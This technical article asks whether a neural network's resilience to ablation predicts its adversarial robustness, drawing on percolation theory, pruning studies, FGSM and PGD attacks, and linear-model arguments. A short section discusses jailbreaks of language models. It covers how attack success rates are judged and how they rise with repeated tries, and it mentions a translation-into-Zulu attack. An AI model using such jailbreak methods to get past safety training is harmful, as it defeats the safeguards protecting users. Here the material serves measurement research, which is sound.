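# Does structural resilience under ablation predict a model's adversarial robustness?

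## What do ablation resilience and adversarial robustness each measure?

Ablation resilience is how much of its performance a trained neural network keeps as an experimenter removes parts of it. Network science has long used similar tests, in which researchers delete nodes from a map of the internet, or species from a food web, to find the percolation threshold, the point at which the whole network falls apart. Adversarial robustness, a concern of machine-learning security, is how well a network keeps behaving correctly on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail, within a stated limit on the attacker. People call success on either test "robustness", but the tests disturb different things, the network's parts and its inputs, so a model that does well on one may do poorly on the other.

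### Neural networks and transformers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the output, called its activation, to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

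Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each block of the model has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron", a stack of neurons that works on each position separately). Both layers take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. Because the heads' outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove one head without changing the others in that layer.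 Later layers then receive a different sum, and some of them partly compensate for the missing head, an effect known as self-repair.

The parts removed in an ablation can be large or small. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights that is a standard test subject, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses models with two to four billion weights. Depending on the model, these have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP layers in total, and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. Removing 5% of the heads is therefore a very different experiment from removing 5% of the neurons.

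### Ablation

To ablate a component is to overwrite its activation and run the rest of the model as usual. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the damage as

Δ = (loss with the component ablated) − (loss of the full model),

and ask that the new value carry no information about the current input. Three choices of value are common: zeros, the component's mean over some set of inputs, and its value on another input drawn at random.

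The replacement value matters because overwriting a component's output has two effects. It deletes what the component had computed about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also mislead later layers by feeding them a value that belongs to a different input or that never occurred in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant value that does the least harm. This constant deletes as much information as the usual choices, so any extra damage from those choices must come from spoofing. They ran the comparison on GPT-2 small, with a task in which the model must work out which of two named people receives an object.

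| Form | What replaces the component's output | Damage from the least harmful constant, as a share of this form's damage (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | 11.1% |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of inputs | 33.0% |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input | 17.7% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as ablation with the least harmful constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation harsher than mean ablation. A stripped-down model had to keep more components to perform well when the removed ones were replaced with zeros instead of means.

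Other comparisons found closer agreement between ablation methods. Li and Subramani ablated whole groups of components that matter for a task, and the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five important heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, cut performance on grade-school maths problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. These results are compatible with Li and Janson's, because a correlation stays high even if one method gives uniformly larger numbers, and the loss of an important component will show under any method. The median component in Li and Janson's test had not been chosen for its importance. A resilience test that removes parts at random removes mostly components like that, so the choice of replacement value probably distorts its results the most.

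*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in designing an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, which token positions to overwrite, and whether to ablate a component's output everywhere or only on its way to one later component. The seven earlier studies it compares used seven different combinations. Miller and colleagues also point out that mean and resample ablation preserve whatever a component outputs regardless of the input, such as generic grammatical processing, while zero ablation destroys it.

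Measurements of ablation resilience can be wrong because of faulty code or an unsuitable performance measure. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited a program that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed its heads together. The program's results for GPT-2 small's 144 heads were almost unrelated to those of a correct ablation (a correlation of 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. GPT-2 small also got 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right before any ablation, so it would look perfectly resilient if accuracy were the only measure.

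To measure a whole model's resilience, researchers remove more and more of its parts and record the remaining performance. The result depends on all of these choices and also on the order of removal, which may be random or may start with the most important parts.

### Adversarial inputs

The standard definition comes from image classification. Let f be a classifier and x an image that f correctly assigns to class y. A change δ makes an adversarial input if

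‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the attacker's limit. Size often means the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how so small a change can have so large an effect. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Shift every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the sum moves by εmn. No input has moved by more than ε, but the total grows with n, and an image has thousands of pixels.

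Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step that changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The resulting image is x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where x is the original image and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, moves the image back within the ε limit if it has gone outside.

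Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network reached 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against an attacker with full access to the network. Any such figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case attack, because the attack used can miss adversarial inputs that exist within the limit. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that one can never be certain a given attack finds the worst case.

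Language models need a different measure because a prompt has no obvious ε. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse, and it may rewrite the whole request. The usual statistic is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person, a list of phrases or another model) counts as successful. A high rate is bad, unlike high robust accuracy.

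Attack success rate also depends heavily on how it is measured. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the responses counted as successes under the first check only translated the request back into English. The rate also rises with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures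 it accurately. A correlation between ablation resilience and attack success rates taken from several different papers would not meet that condition.

### Three disturbances, and two meanings of "attack"

A model computes f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the weights. An adversarial attack changes x and leaves the model unchanged. Ablation keeps x the same and overwrites an activation partway through the computation. A weight perturbation changes θ, for instance by adding noise or rounding the weights to fewer digits. Some ablations are equivalent to weight perturbations. For example, zeroing a neuron's output has the same effect as zeroing all of its outgoing weights.

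Engineers who study hardware faults usually treat lost neurons and damaged weights together. In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) simulate both and call a network fault tolerant if the faulty version's output stays within ε of the intact version's. This ε limits the change in the output, whereas the ε in the adversarial definition limits the change in the input. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) proposed treating adversarial inputs as faults too, calling them "external" and the loss of neurons "internal". They argued that modern networks may tolerate internal faults to some degree but not external ones, though their experiments disturbed only the inputs.

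Ablation resilience and adversarial robustness can both be called "robustness" without going together. In *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, a review of network science, Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) hold that a claim of robustness has no definite meaning until it names the system, the property that should survive, the disturbances and the measure of how well the property survives. If two tests differ in any of these four, their results need not correlate. For example, one study in the review found that food webs with more links withstand the loss of species better, while another found the reverse for networks of species that benefit one another.

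"Attack" is also ambiguous. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, uses "error" for the removal of random nodes and "attack" for the removal of the most connected nodes first. In their simulated scale-free networks, where a few nodes have very many links, removing 5% of nodes at random left the average distance between nodes unchanged, while removing the most connected 5% doubled it. In machine learning, an attack is normally a search for an input that makes the model fail, and no part of the model is removed. A paper on the "attack robustness" of a neural network could therefore be about either procedure, and readers would have to check its methods section to find out which. "Targeted removal" is a safer name for removing the most connected nodes first.

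### What it would mean for one to predict the other

The claim that ablation resilience predicts adversarial robustness has at least three readings, and each calls for its own experiment.

The claim that ablation resilience predicts adversarial robustness may be about how models compare with one another. Testing it would mean measuring both properties in a few dozen models and checking whether the rankings agree. Agreement would help someone choosing between models, but model size alone could produce it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, and a larger network may also have more redundant parts.

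The claim may instead be that, within a single model, the images it misclassifies after losing a few neurons are also the ones that a small δ can flip. This could easily be true even if the models that are more resilient to ablation are not the more adversarially robust ones. An image that the model barely classifies correctly is likely to flip under any disturbance, and we can infer little from that about whether this model is safer than another.

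The strongest reading of the question is that making a model more resilient to either ablation or adversarial inputs also makes it more resilient to the other. Duddu and colleagues tested one direction by training image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs, and reported that fault tolerance fell. They measured fault tolerance indirectly, as the gap between training and test accuracy.

A positive answer on any reading would be useful in practice, because the result of an adversarial robustness test depends on how well the test searches for attacks. One of the jailbreak methods that Nguyen and colleagues ran takes 250 optimisation steps for each request, with 512 candidate changes at every step, and a better method next year could overturn the result. Ablating each part in turn requires no search for attacks. Huang's main run on GPT-2 small, which included all 144 heads, took 199 seconds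 on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, and a rerun with more examples took 429 seconds. Computing time does rise for larger models and for combinations of parts. There are 10,296 possible pairs of 144 heads, and finding the most damaging set of twenty would itself require a search.

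## What is a percolation threshold, and does a neural network have one?

A percolation threshold is the fraction of a network's nodes or links whose removal breaks it into disconnected pieces. The concept comes from physics, where researchers used it to study whether fluid can pass through a porous material. In a neural network, the equivalent question is whether information can still get from the input to the output after an experimenter deletes some of the neurons or links. An ordinary layered network has such a threshold. In a network a few hundred neurons wide, it is above 99% for random deletions, but accuracy can collapse after the loss of only a few per cent of the links.

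### Random removal

Suppose that nodes disappear at random from a large network, such as routers from the internet. At first, small clusters break off, but most of the surviving nodes still belong to one connected piece, the giant component, which holds a finite fraction of all nodes however large the network is. When the fraction of nodes removed reaches the percolation threshold, the giant component breaks into fragments. Barabási's textbook, *Network Science*, describes this as percolation in reverse. In the usual version, one scatters pebbles over a grid, and a cluster of neighbouring pebbles that spans the grid appears quite suddenly once the pebbles are dense enough. Removing pebbles breaks up this cluster just as suddenly.

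Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, calculated where the threshold lies. Pick a link at random and follow it to the node at one end. One of that node's links is the one just followed, so the connected piece can keep growing only if the node has, on average, at least one more. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to turn up in this way as a node with one, because ten times as many links lead to it. The average number of links at such a node is therefore higher than the ordinary average ⟨k⟩. It is

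K = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩,

the mean of the squared number of links divided by the mean number of links. A giant component exists if K is greater than 2.

Now remove a random fraction f of the nodes. A node at the end of a link had K − 1 onward links on average, and a share 1 − f of these still lead to a surviving node. The connected piece stops growing when (1 − f)(K − 1) falls to 1, which puts the threshold at

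f_c = 1 − 1/(K − 1).

In a random graph, every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, and the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean is 4, the mean square is 4² + 4 = 20. Then K = 20/4 = 5 and f_c = 1 − 1/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so three quarters of the nodes must be removed to break up the giant component. Removing that many leaves each remaining node with an average of one link instead of four, which matches the known result that a random graph loses its giant component exactly when its mean number of links per node falls to 1.

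The formula uses only two averages, but it assumes that nodes are linked at random and that short loops are rare. A layered neural network needs a separate calculation because neither assumption holds. Its links run only between neighbouring layers, and neurons in the same layer share most of their neighbours.

### Hubs and targeted removal

Because K depends on squared link counts, a few very well connected nodes, or hubs, raise it sharply. Suppose 1% of the nodes in a large, randomly wired network have 202 links each and the other 99% have 2 each. The mean is still 4, as in the random graph above, but the mean square is 412, so K = 103 and f_c = 0.99. Random removal mostly hits nodes with two links, and the surviving hubs hold the rest together until about 99% of all nodes have been removed.

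If the hubs are removed first, however, the network breaks into small pieces after losing 1% of its nodes. The hubs account for just over half of all link ends, so each remaining node loses about one of its two links. A node at the end of a remaining link then has about half an onward link on average, which is less than the one needed for a connected piece to keep growing.

Many real networks have hubs. In some, the share of nodes with k links falls off roughly as k to the power −α. Cohen and colleagues showed that if α is 3 or less, the mean square of k grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold for random removal approaches 1. They estimated a threshold above 0.99 for the internet, where α is about 2.5. *Network Science* applies the formula to a map of 192,244 routers and gets 0.972, while its direct estimate is 0.92. The idealised power law overstates the threshold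 a little, but on any of these figures random failures would almost never break up the internet.

Albert and colleagues had already traced the difference between random and targeted removal to the hubs. They drew two example networks, each with 130 nodes and 215 links. In the network with hubs, the five most connected nodes linked directly to more than 60% of all nodes, compared with 27% in the other. They also tested a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Deleting the most connected 2.5% of nodes more than tripled the average distance between those remaining, while deleting the same number at random did not change it.

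If a network's threshold for random removal predicted its threshold for targeted removal, one test could stand in for the other. The estimates in *Network Science* suggest that it does so only loosely. Here are five of the ten networks for which the book gives both:

| Network | Threshold, random removal | Threshold, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Internet | 0.92 | 0.16 |
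| Scientific collaboration | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Power grid | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Citations | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Three of these networks have the same threshold for random removal, but their thresholds for targeted removal differ by a factor of nearly seven. The power grid withstands targeted removal much better than the email network does, even though it withstands random removal much worse. The two thresholds are still somewhat related. Among all ten networks, the three that best withstand random removal (film actors, citations and the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*) are also the three that best withstand targeted removal.

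Even the targeted threshold is uncertain, because no one knows an efficient way to find the most damaging set of nodes. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, point out that an exhaustive search of a network with only 50 nodes would mean testing 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Researchers instead rank the nodes, most simply by number of links, and remove them in that order. *Latent Geometry-Driven Network Automata for Complex Network Dismantling* (2025) covers 1,475 real networks and finds that rankings based on how far apart a node's neighbours lie in the network break networks up faster than earlier methods do. Any threshold measured with one ranking is therefore an upper limit, since a better ranking could break the network sooner. Robust accuracy measured with a single attack is likewise an upper limit, since a stronger attack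 could lower it.

### The robustness index R

The threshold marks only the point of final collapse. A network that has already lost half of its nodes from the giant component may be useless long before then. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, a follow-up by Cohen's group, made this point about targeted removal, and Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks*, proposed a measure that takes the whole decline into account. Remove the most connected node, recount everyone's links, remove the node that is now the most connected, and continue until nothing is left. The robustness index is

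R = (1/N) · [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)],

where N is the number of nodes and s(Q) is the share of the original nodes that belong to the largest connected piece after Q removals. R is the average height of the curve that shows the decline.

The index runs from 1/N to 0.5. A star, in which one central node connects all the others, scores 1/N because removing the central node first leaves only isolated nodes. A network in which every node links to every other scores about 0.5 because it never breaks up, so its largest piece shrinks only by the nodes removed.

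Schneider and colleagues tried the index on the European power grid (1,254 generators and 1,811 lines) and on the worldwide internet at the level of service providers (1,098 providers and 6,089 connections). They swapped the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links and kept a swap only if it raised R without increasing the total length of cable. After changes to 5.5% of the links, R had risen by 45% for the grid and 55% for the internet, while the threshold for targeted removal stayed practically the same. The swaps don't change how many links each node has, so K stays the same and the formula for random removal gives the same threshold as before.

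R has variants that suit neural networks better. *Enhancing network robustness for malicious attacks* (2012) extends it to the removal of links, which is closer to deleting a neural network's weights. Accuracy can also replace the size of the largest piece, which makes R the average accuracy over a full course of ablation. Either way, R depends on the order of removal, as Schwarze and colleagues stress, so its value means little unless that order is stated.

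### Does a connected network work?

Artime and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that a system must at least be connected to function. They add that researchers disagree on how small the largest connected piece must become before the system counts as broken. Published studies have used cutoffs from 1% to 80% of the original size.

Schwarze and colleagues doubt that connectedness is the right thing to measure in many systems. A cell's metabolism can work well as several separate networks, each making its own products, and a study they review found that the rate at which a metabolic system builds new biomass has little to do with several measures of connectedness. Physical connections can also be unusable, as when rules about which internet providers may pass on whose data rule out many existing paths. Besides the conflicting results on food webs and density, the review describes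 one study which found that networks survive the loss of nodes better if well-connected nodes tend to link to each other, and another, on networks with several layers of links, which found the opposite. Such findings don't provide a general rule for designing a robust structure.

A neural network needs at least one path from its input to its output. Without one, the output cannot depend on the input, and the network gives the same answer to every image. But having a path is far from enough to make the network's answers correct.

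### Paths through a layered network

The simplest neural network to analyse has L hidden layers, each with W neurons, and every neuron has a link to every neuron in the next layer. Delete each hidden neuron independently with probability p. A single survivor in each layer is enough to keep a path open, because it has a link to whichever neurons survive in the layers before and after it. The path breaks only if some layer loses all of its neurons. For any one layer, the chance of that is p multiplied by itself W times, or pᵂ. All L layers must avoid it, so a path survives with probability

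(1 − pᵂ)ᴸ.

In *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, Devlin and Sanders (2025) prove this formula and study how it behaves in very deep networks.

For W = 512 and L = 12, the chance of losing every path after removing 90% of the neurons is less than one in a billion billion. At 99%, a path still survives 93% of the time. The probability of survival drops to one half only at p of about 0.994, when an average of three neurons remain in each layer. At p = 0.999, a path survives less than once in 50,000 trials. So this network has a fairly sharp threshold, but it is very unlikely to classify inputs correctly with three neurons per layer.

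Targeted removal gives a different number that is no more informative. The way to cut every path by removing the fewest neurons is to delete one entire layer, which takes 512 of the 6,144 hidden neurons, or 8.3%. For layers of equal width, that share is always 1/L, whatever the network has learned. Ranking neurons by their number of links does not help either, because every neuron within a layer has the same number. This network therefore has no hubs of the kind that matter for the internet.

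Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove the threshold altogether. The residual stream of a transformer works this way, so an experimenter can delete every attention head and every MLP neuron and still leave a path from the input to the output. Each token's initial vector then reaches the output unchanged, so the model can predict the next token only from the current one, even though its percolation threshold is as high as possible.

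A more serious problem with using topology as a measure is that training does not change it. A freshly initialised network with random weights has the same layers and links as the trained one, so the formula gives both the same score. It also gives the same score to an ordinary image classifier and to one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method to resist adversarial inputs, provided they share an architecture. The score therefore cannot predict which of the two an attacker will fool. At most it could help compare different architectures, for which researchers have also tried finer graph measures such as curvature and entropy.

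### Width, depth and dropout

Devlin and Sanders asked when the threshold lies between 0 and 1 as network depth goes to infinity. They were interested in dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that neurons learn to rely less on one another. If dropout cuts every path, the network can't learn anything from that step about how labels depend on inputs.

The answer turns on how fast the width grows with depth. The expected number of layers that lose all their neurons is L·pᵂ. If W stays small while L grows, there will eventually be an empty layer somewhere, however few neurons one deletes, and the threshold is 0. If W grows quickly, empty layers become vanishingly rare and the threshold is 1. The boundary lies at W = c·log L, where log is the natural logarithm and c is a constant. There the expected number of empty layers becomes L raised to the power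 1 + c·log p, which grows with depth if p is above

p_c = exp(−1/c)

and shrinks if p is below it. At p_c itself, a path survives with a probability that tends to 1/e, or about 37%.

For the threshold to be one half, a network with a thousand layers would have to be about ten neurons wide, and one with a million layers about twenty. For the network with 12 layers of 512 neurons, c is about 206 and p_c is 0.995, close to the value found above. Deleting individual links is even less likely to cut the network, since roughly W² links join each layer to the next. For link deletion, the width needs to grow only like the square root of log L for the threshold to lie between 0 and 1. Devlin and Sanders could locate that threshold only within a range.

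Devlin and Sanders also proved that missing paths can stall training. The expected distance that the weights move from their starting values is at most a constant times the probability that a path survives, times the sum of the step sizes. In very deep networks of fixed width, this probability shrinks exponentially with depth. If half of the links are dropped at random and the step sizes are proportional to 1/t, where t is the training step, the number of steps needed to move the weights a fixed distance grows faster than exponentially with depth. The proof covers networks without biases, the constants that neurons normally add to their weighted sums, and the extension to networks with biases is heuristic. Devlin and Sanders say they have not shown that practical architectures are ever narrow enough for this to matter. At the original dropout rate of one half, a layer of 512 neurons would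 lose all of them with probability 2⁻⁵¹², which is negligible.

### Pruning with retraining

A threshold in accuracy is a more promising idea, because accuracy depends on the weights. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, looked for one by pruning, which permanently deletes links. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional network on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), which have ten classes each. At each of 5,000 equal steps, they deleted the links with the smallest weights and then retrained the rest.

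Removing up to 98% of the links caused little loss of accuracy. On MNIST, the fully connected network's accuracy started at 97.03% and collapsed when fewer than 1% of its links remained. On KMNIST, it started at 86.06%, declined earlier and more gradually, and then collapsed sharply when about 1.2% of the links remained. The convolutional network behaved similarly.

Pesce and colleagues interpret the collapse as a phase transition like the one in percolation. Near such a transition, the quantity of interest follows a power law. If d is the share of links that remain and d_c is its value at the collapse, then

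accuracy ∝ (d − d_c)^μ,

and they fit a second law of the same form to the variety of classes that the network predicts. The exponent μ matters because percolation theory predicts that systems with very different details share the same exponents. Pruned networks with matching exponents would be evidence that one mechanism makes them all collapse.

The evidence for shared exponents is thin so far. Pesce and colleagues call their exponents "qualitatively consistent", but they tested only four combinations of network and dataset, and statistical fluctuations prevented a reliable estimate for one of them, the fully connected network on KMNIST. A real phase transition also gets sharper as the system grows, and testing that would require networks of increasing size. Finally, accuracy does not fall to zero as the giant component does in percolation, because guessing among ten equally common classes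 is right 10% of the time. The power law can therefore describe only the accuracy above chance.

It is also unclear whether accuracy collapsed because the paths had gone. Pesce and colleagues found that, even after the collapse, the network was not completely undecided about individual images. They take this as a sign that some information still got through from input to output. If so, accuracy collapsed before the last path was lost. But a network with no paths left could also favour some classes over others, because its biases would produce the same uneven output for every image. Counting the surviving paths at each step would show whether any remained when accuracy collapsed.

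Pesce and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of surviving links matters. They repeatedly swapped the end points of pairs of links in the pruned network, which scrambles the wiring but leaves every neuron with the same number of links. They then trained the scrambled networks from the original starting weights. For comparison, they tried to train networks of the same size with links chosen completely at random. The scrambled networks learned, though less well than the full network, while the random ones could not be trained. The researchers conclude that the number of links at each neuron, a property of the network's topology, affects its ability to learn.

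That conclusion supports network science and qualifies the argument against topology above. An architecture's graph never changes in training, but the graph of links that survive pruning carries some information about what the network learned. However, the experiment does not isolate the cause. Fixing the number of links at every neuron also fixes the number in every layer, and a random choice of links may leave too few in a layer that needs many. A comparison with random networks that have the same number of links in each layer as the pruned network would separate the two explanations. The experiment also tests whether a sparse network can learn, whereas ablation resilience is about what a trained network can still do after losing parts.

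### Removal without retraining

Retraining after every cut lets the network recover, and Pesce and colleagues report that performance degrades rapidly without it. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (Sulyok, Palla and colleagues, 2026) tests ablation resilience more directly, by removing links after training and never retraining. The networks have three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and are sparse from the start, with only 1% of the possible links into each hidden layer. Between rounds of training, Sulyok and colleagues replaced the weakest links with new ones, placed either at random or where a prediction rule expected a link. After training, they removed links in three orders and averaged the results over 32 networks for each of four image datasets.

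| Study | Links removed first | Retraining | When accuracy collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesce and colleagues | Weakest | After every step | At about 99% removed |
| Sulyok and colleagues | Weakest | None | Beyond 80% removed |
| Sulyok and colleagues | Random | None | Gradual decline, lowest at about 80% removed |
| Sulyok and colleagues | Strongest | None | At 1–5% removed |

The percentages in the first row are for a fully connected or convolutional network, and those in the other rows are for networks that had already lost 99% of their possible links. When the strongest links are removed first, accuracy falls almost vertically to its lowest level. The paper's discussion section gives 3–10% for this drop instead of 1–5%, but the comparison still holds. Removing 80% of a network's links may destroy almost none of its accuracy or almost all of it, depending on which links are removed.

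Connectivity cannot explain these differences. A neuron in the second or third hidden layer has ten incoming links on average. After the strongest 5% are removed, it still has nine or ten, and the image still has thousands of routes to the output, but accuracy is already as low as it will get. The strongest links carry most of what the network has learned, much as a few critical neurons do in some language models, so removing them destroys the computation while leaving the graph nearly intact. Random removal also looks unlike percolation, because accuracy falls at a roughly steady rate from the first links removed, without a threshold.

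The order of removal affects which training method looks better. Networks that regrew their links at random did better under weakest-first removal on all four datasets. Networks that used the prediction rule did slightly better under random removal on three of the four, and the results for strongest-first removal were split. Sulyok and colleagues suggest that this is because random regrowth produces more links of medium to large weight. Such a network still has strong links after the weak ones are removed, but a random cut is also more likely to remove a link that matters. The differences between the two training methods are small, far smaller than those between the three removal orders, and some of the paper's statements about them conflict. According to its results section, the prediction rule withstands random noise in the weights better on every dataset, but according to its discussion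 section, random regrowth does.

The paper's abstract lists "adversarial attack" among the tests, but in the experiments this meant removing the strongest links first, not altering images to fool the network. Pesce and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs either. Neither study can therefore show whether a network that keeps its accuracy as links are removed also keeps it when an attacker changes the pixels. Changing the pixels doesn't change the network's paths, so if the two kinds of robustness are related, the relation must come from the weights and how the network uses them.

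The missing measurement would be easy to add to either experiment by running PGD on the network after each round of removal and plotting robust accuracy next to ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy, because a network that misclassifies the original image also counts as failing under attack, so it must collapse at the same point or sooner. The open questions are how much sooner it collapses and whether the networks that withstand the most removal also keep their robust accuracy longest.

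## Must a model that survives losing parts also resist adversarial inputs?

No, a classifier can give the right answer after losing 99% of its parts and still fail when an attacker shifts every input value by a tiny amount. The reverse can also happen, with a classifier that withstands large shifts but fails as soon as it loses a single part. Arithmetic is enough to prove that both cases are possible. Experiments are needed only to find out whether the two properties tend to go together in the networks that people train.

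### Three linear models

Take a classifier that multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the sum determines the class. Suppose every weight is 1 and the correct answer for a given input is positive. A feature's strength is its value on this input, and losing the feature sets its contribution to zero.

Model A adds up 1,000 features of strength 0.01, which gives a sum of 10. If it loses 990 of them, the sum is 0.1, which is still positive, so the model still gives the right answer. But if an attacker lowers every feature by just over 0.01, the sum turns negative and the answer is wrong.

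Model B uses one feature of strength 1. Removing it leaves a sum of 0, which gives the model no basis for a decision. But an attacker must lower the feature by more than 1 to flip the answer, a hundred times the shift needed to flip Model A's.

Model C adds up 1,000 features of strength 1 and passes both tests.

| Model | Sum | Features it can lose | Shift in every feature that flips it | Total change that flips it |
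|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 999 of 1,000 | Above 0.01 | Above 10 |
| B | 1 | None | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| C | 1,000 | 999 of 1,000 | Above 1 | Above 1,000 |

A model with a single feature of strength 0.01 would fail both tests. All four combinations are possible, so neither property implies the other.

### The two margins

Write the sum as S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where x is the input and w the weights, and suppose again that the correct answer is positive. Deleting feature i lowers S by

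wᵢxᵢ.

The worst that an attacker can do with shifts of at most ε per feature, by the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, is to lower S by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

The answer flips once ε exceeds S divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That ratio is the average strength per unit of weight, so adding more features of the same strength leaves it unchanged. Model C therefore resists the attacker no better than Model B, despite having a thousand times as many features. The effect of deleting a feature depends instead on its share of S, which shrinks as features are added.

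A model can survive ablation but not an adversary because ablation deletes some contributions and leaves the others unchanged, while an adversary makes small, coordinated changes to all of them. If each of Model A's features shifted by 0.02 in a random direction, the shifts would mostly cancel and typically change the sum by about 0.02 × √1,000 ≈ 0.6. If the shifts all moved the sum the same way, they would change it by 20. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they trained a network on images of digits with random noise of ±ε at every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial inputs, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

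The ranking of the models also depends on the attacker's limit. If the limit applies to the total change across all features, the best attack puts the whole change on the feature with the largest weight and lowers S by ε times that weight. A successful attack now needs a total change of 10 on Model A but only 1 on Model B, so Model A is more robust. Deleting a feature is also a change concentrated in one place, so ablation resilience should correlate more strongly with robustness to attackers who concentrate their changes.

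*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) contains a close precedent, which compares a classifier that uses a single strong feature with one that sums many weak ones. Each resists one kind of attacker and fails against the other. For the task in that paper, no classifier's average error rate under the two attacks can be lower than that of a constant guess. According to *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), earlier researchers recommended spreading weights evenly to make linear classifiers harder to evade. By the formulas above, this helps against an attacker whose total change is limited, but not against one who can alter every feature slightly.

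### Why training favours weak features

Model C is the best of the three, but the data may not contain a thousand strong features. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) analyses a task with one feature moderately correlated with the class and many only weakly correlated with it. The stronger feature alone might give 95% accuracy. Combining the weak ones gives almost perfect accuracy, so a model trained in the ordinary way relies on them. If η is their average strength, an attacker can make them look like features of the wrong class by shifting each one by 2η.

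The paper's theorem shows that if the strong feature has accuracy p, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against that attacker. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

Real features are also noisy, which makes pooling less resilient to ablation than Model A suggests. Suppose that 1,000 weak features have an average strength of 0.095 and that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then has the right sign 99.9% of the time. This falls to 98.3% when half of the features are removed, 83% when 90% are removed, and 62% when 99% are removed. An attacker can still bring accuracy close to zero by shifting every feature by 0.19, less than a fifth of its standard deviation. So the two tests still give contrasting results, but only for moderate amounts of ablation.

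### From linear models to deep networks

The attack formula holds approximately for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose nearly linear units because they make networks easier to train. For a small ε, an attack therefore changes the output by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which take the place of the weights. FGSM relies on this approximation. On a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, where FGSM is exact, a shift of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The 89.4% above is for a deep network under the same size of shift, so the approximation is accurate enough for the attack to succeed there too.

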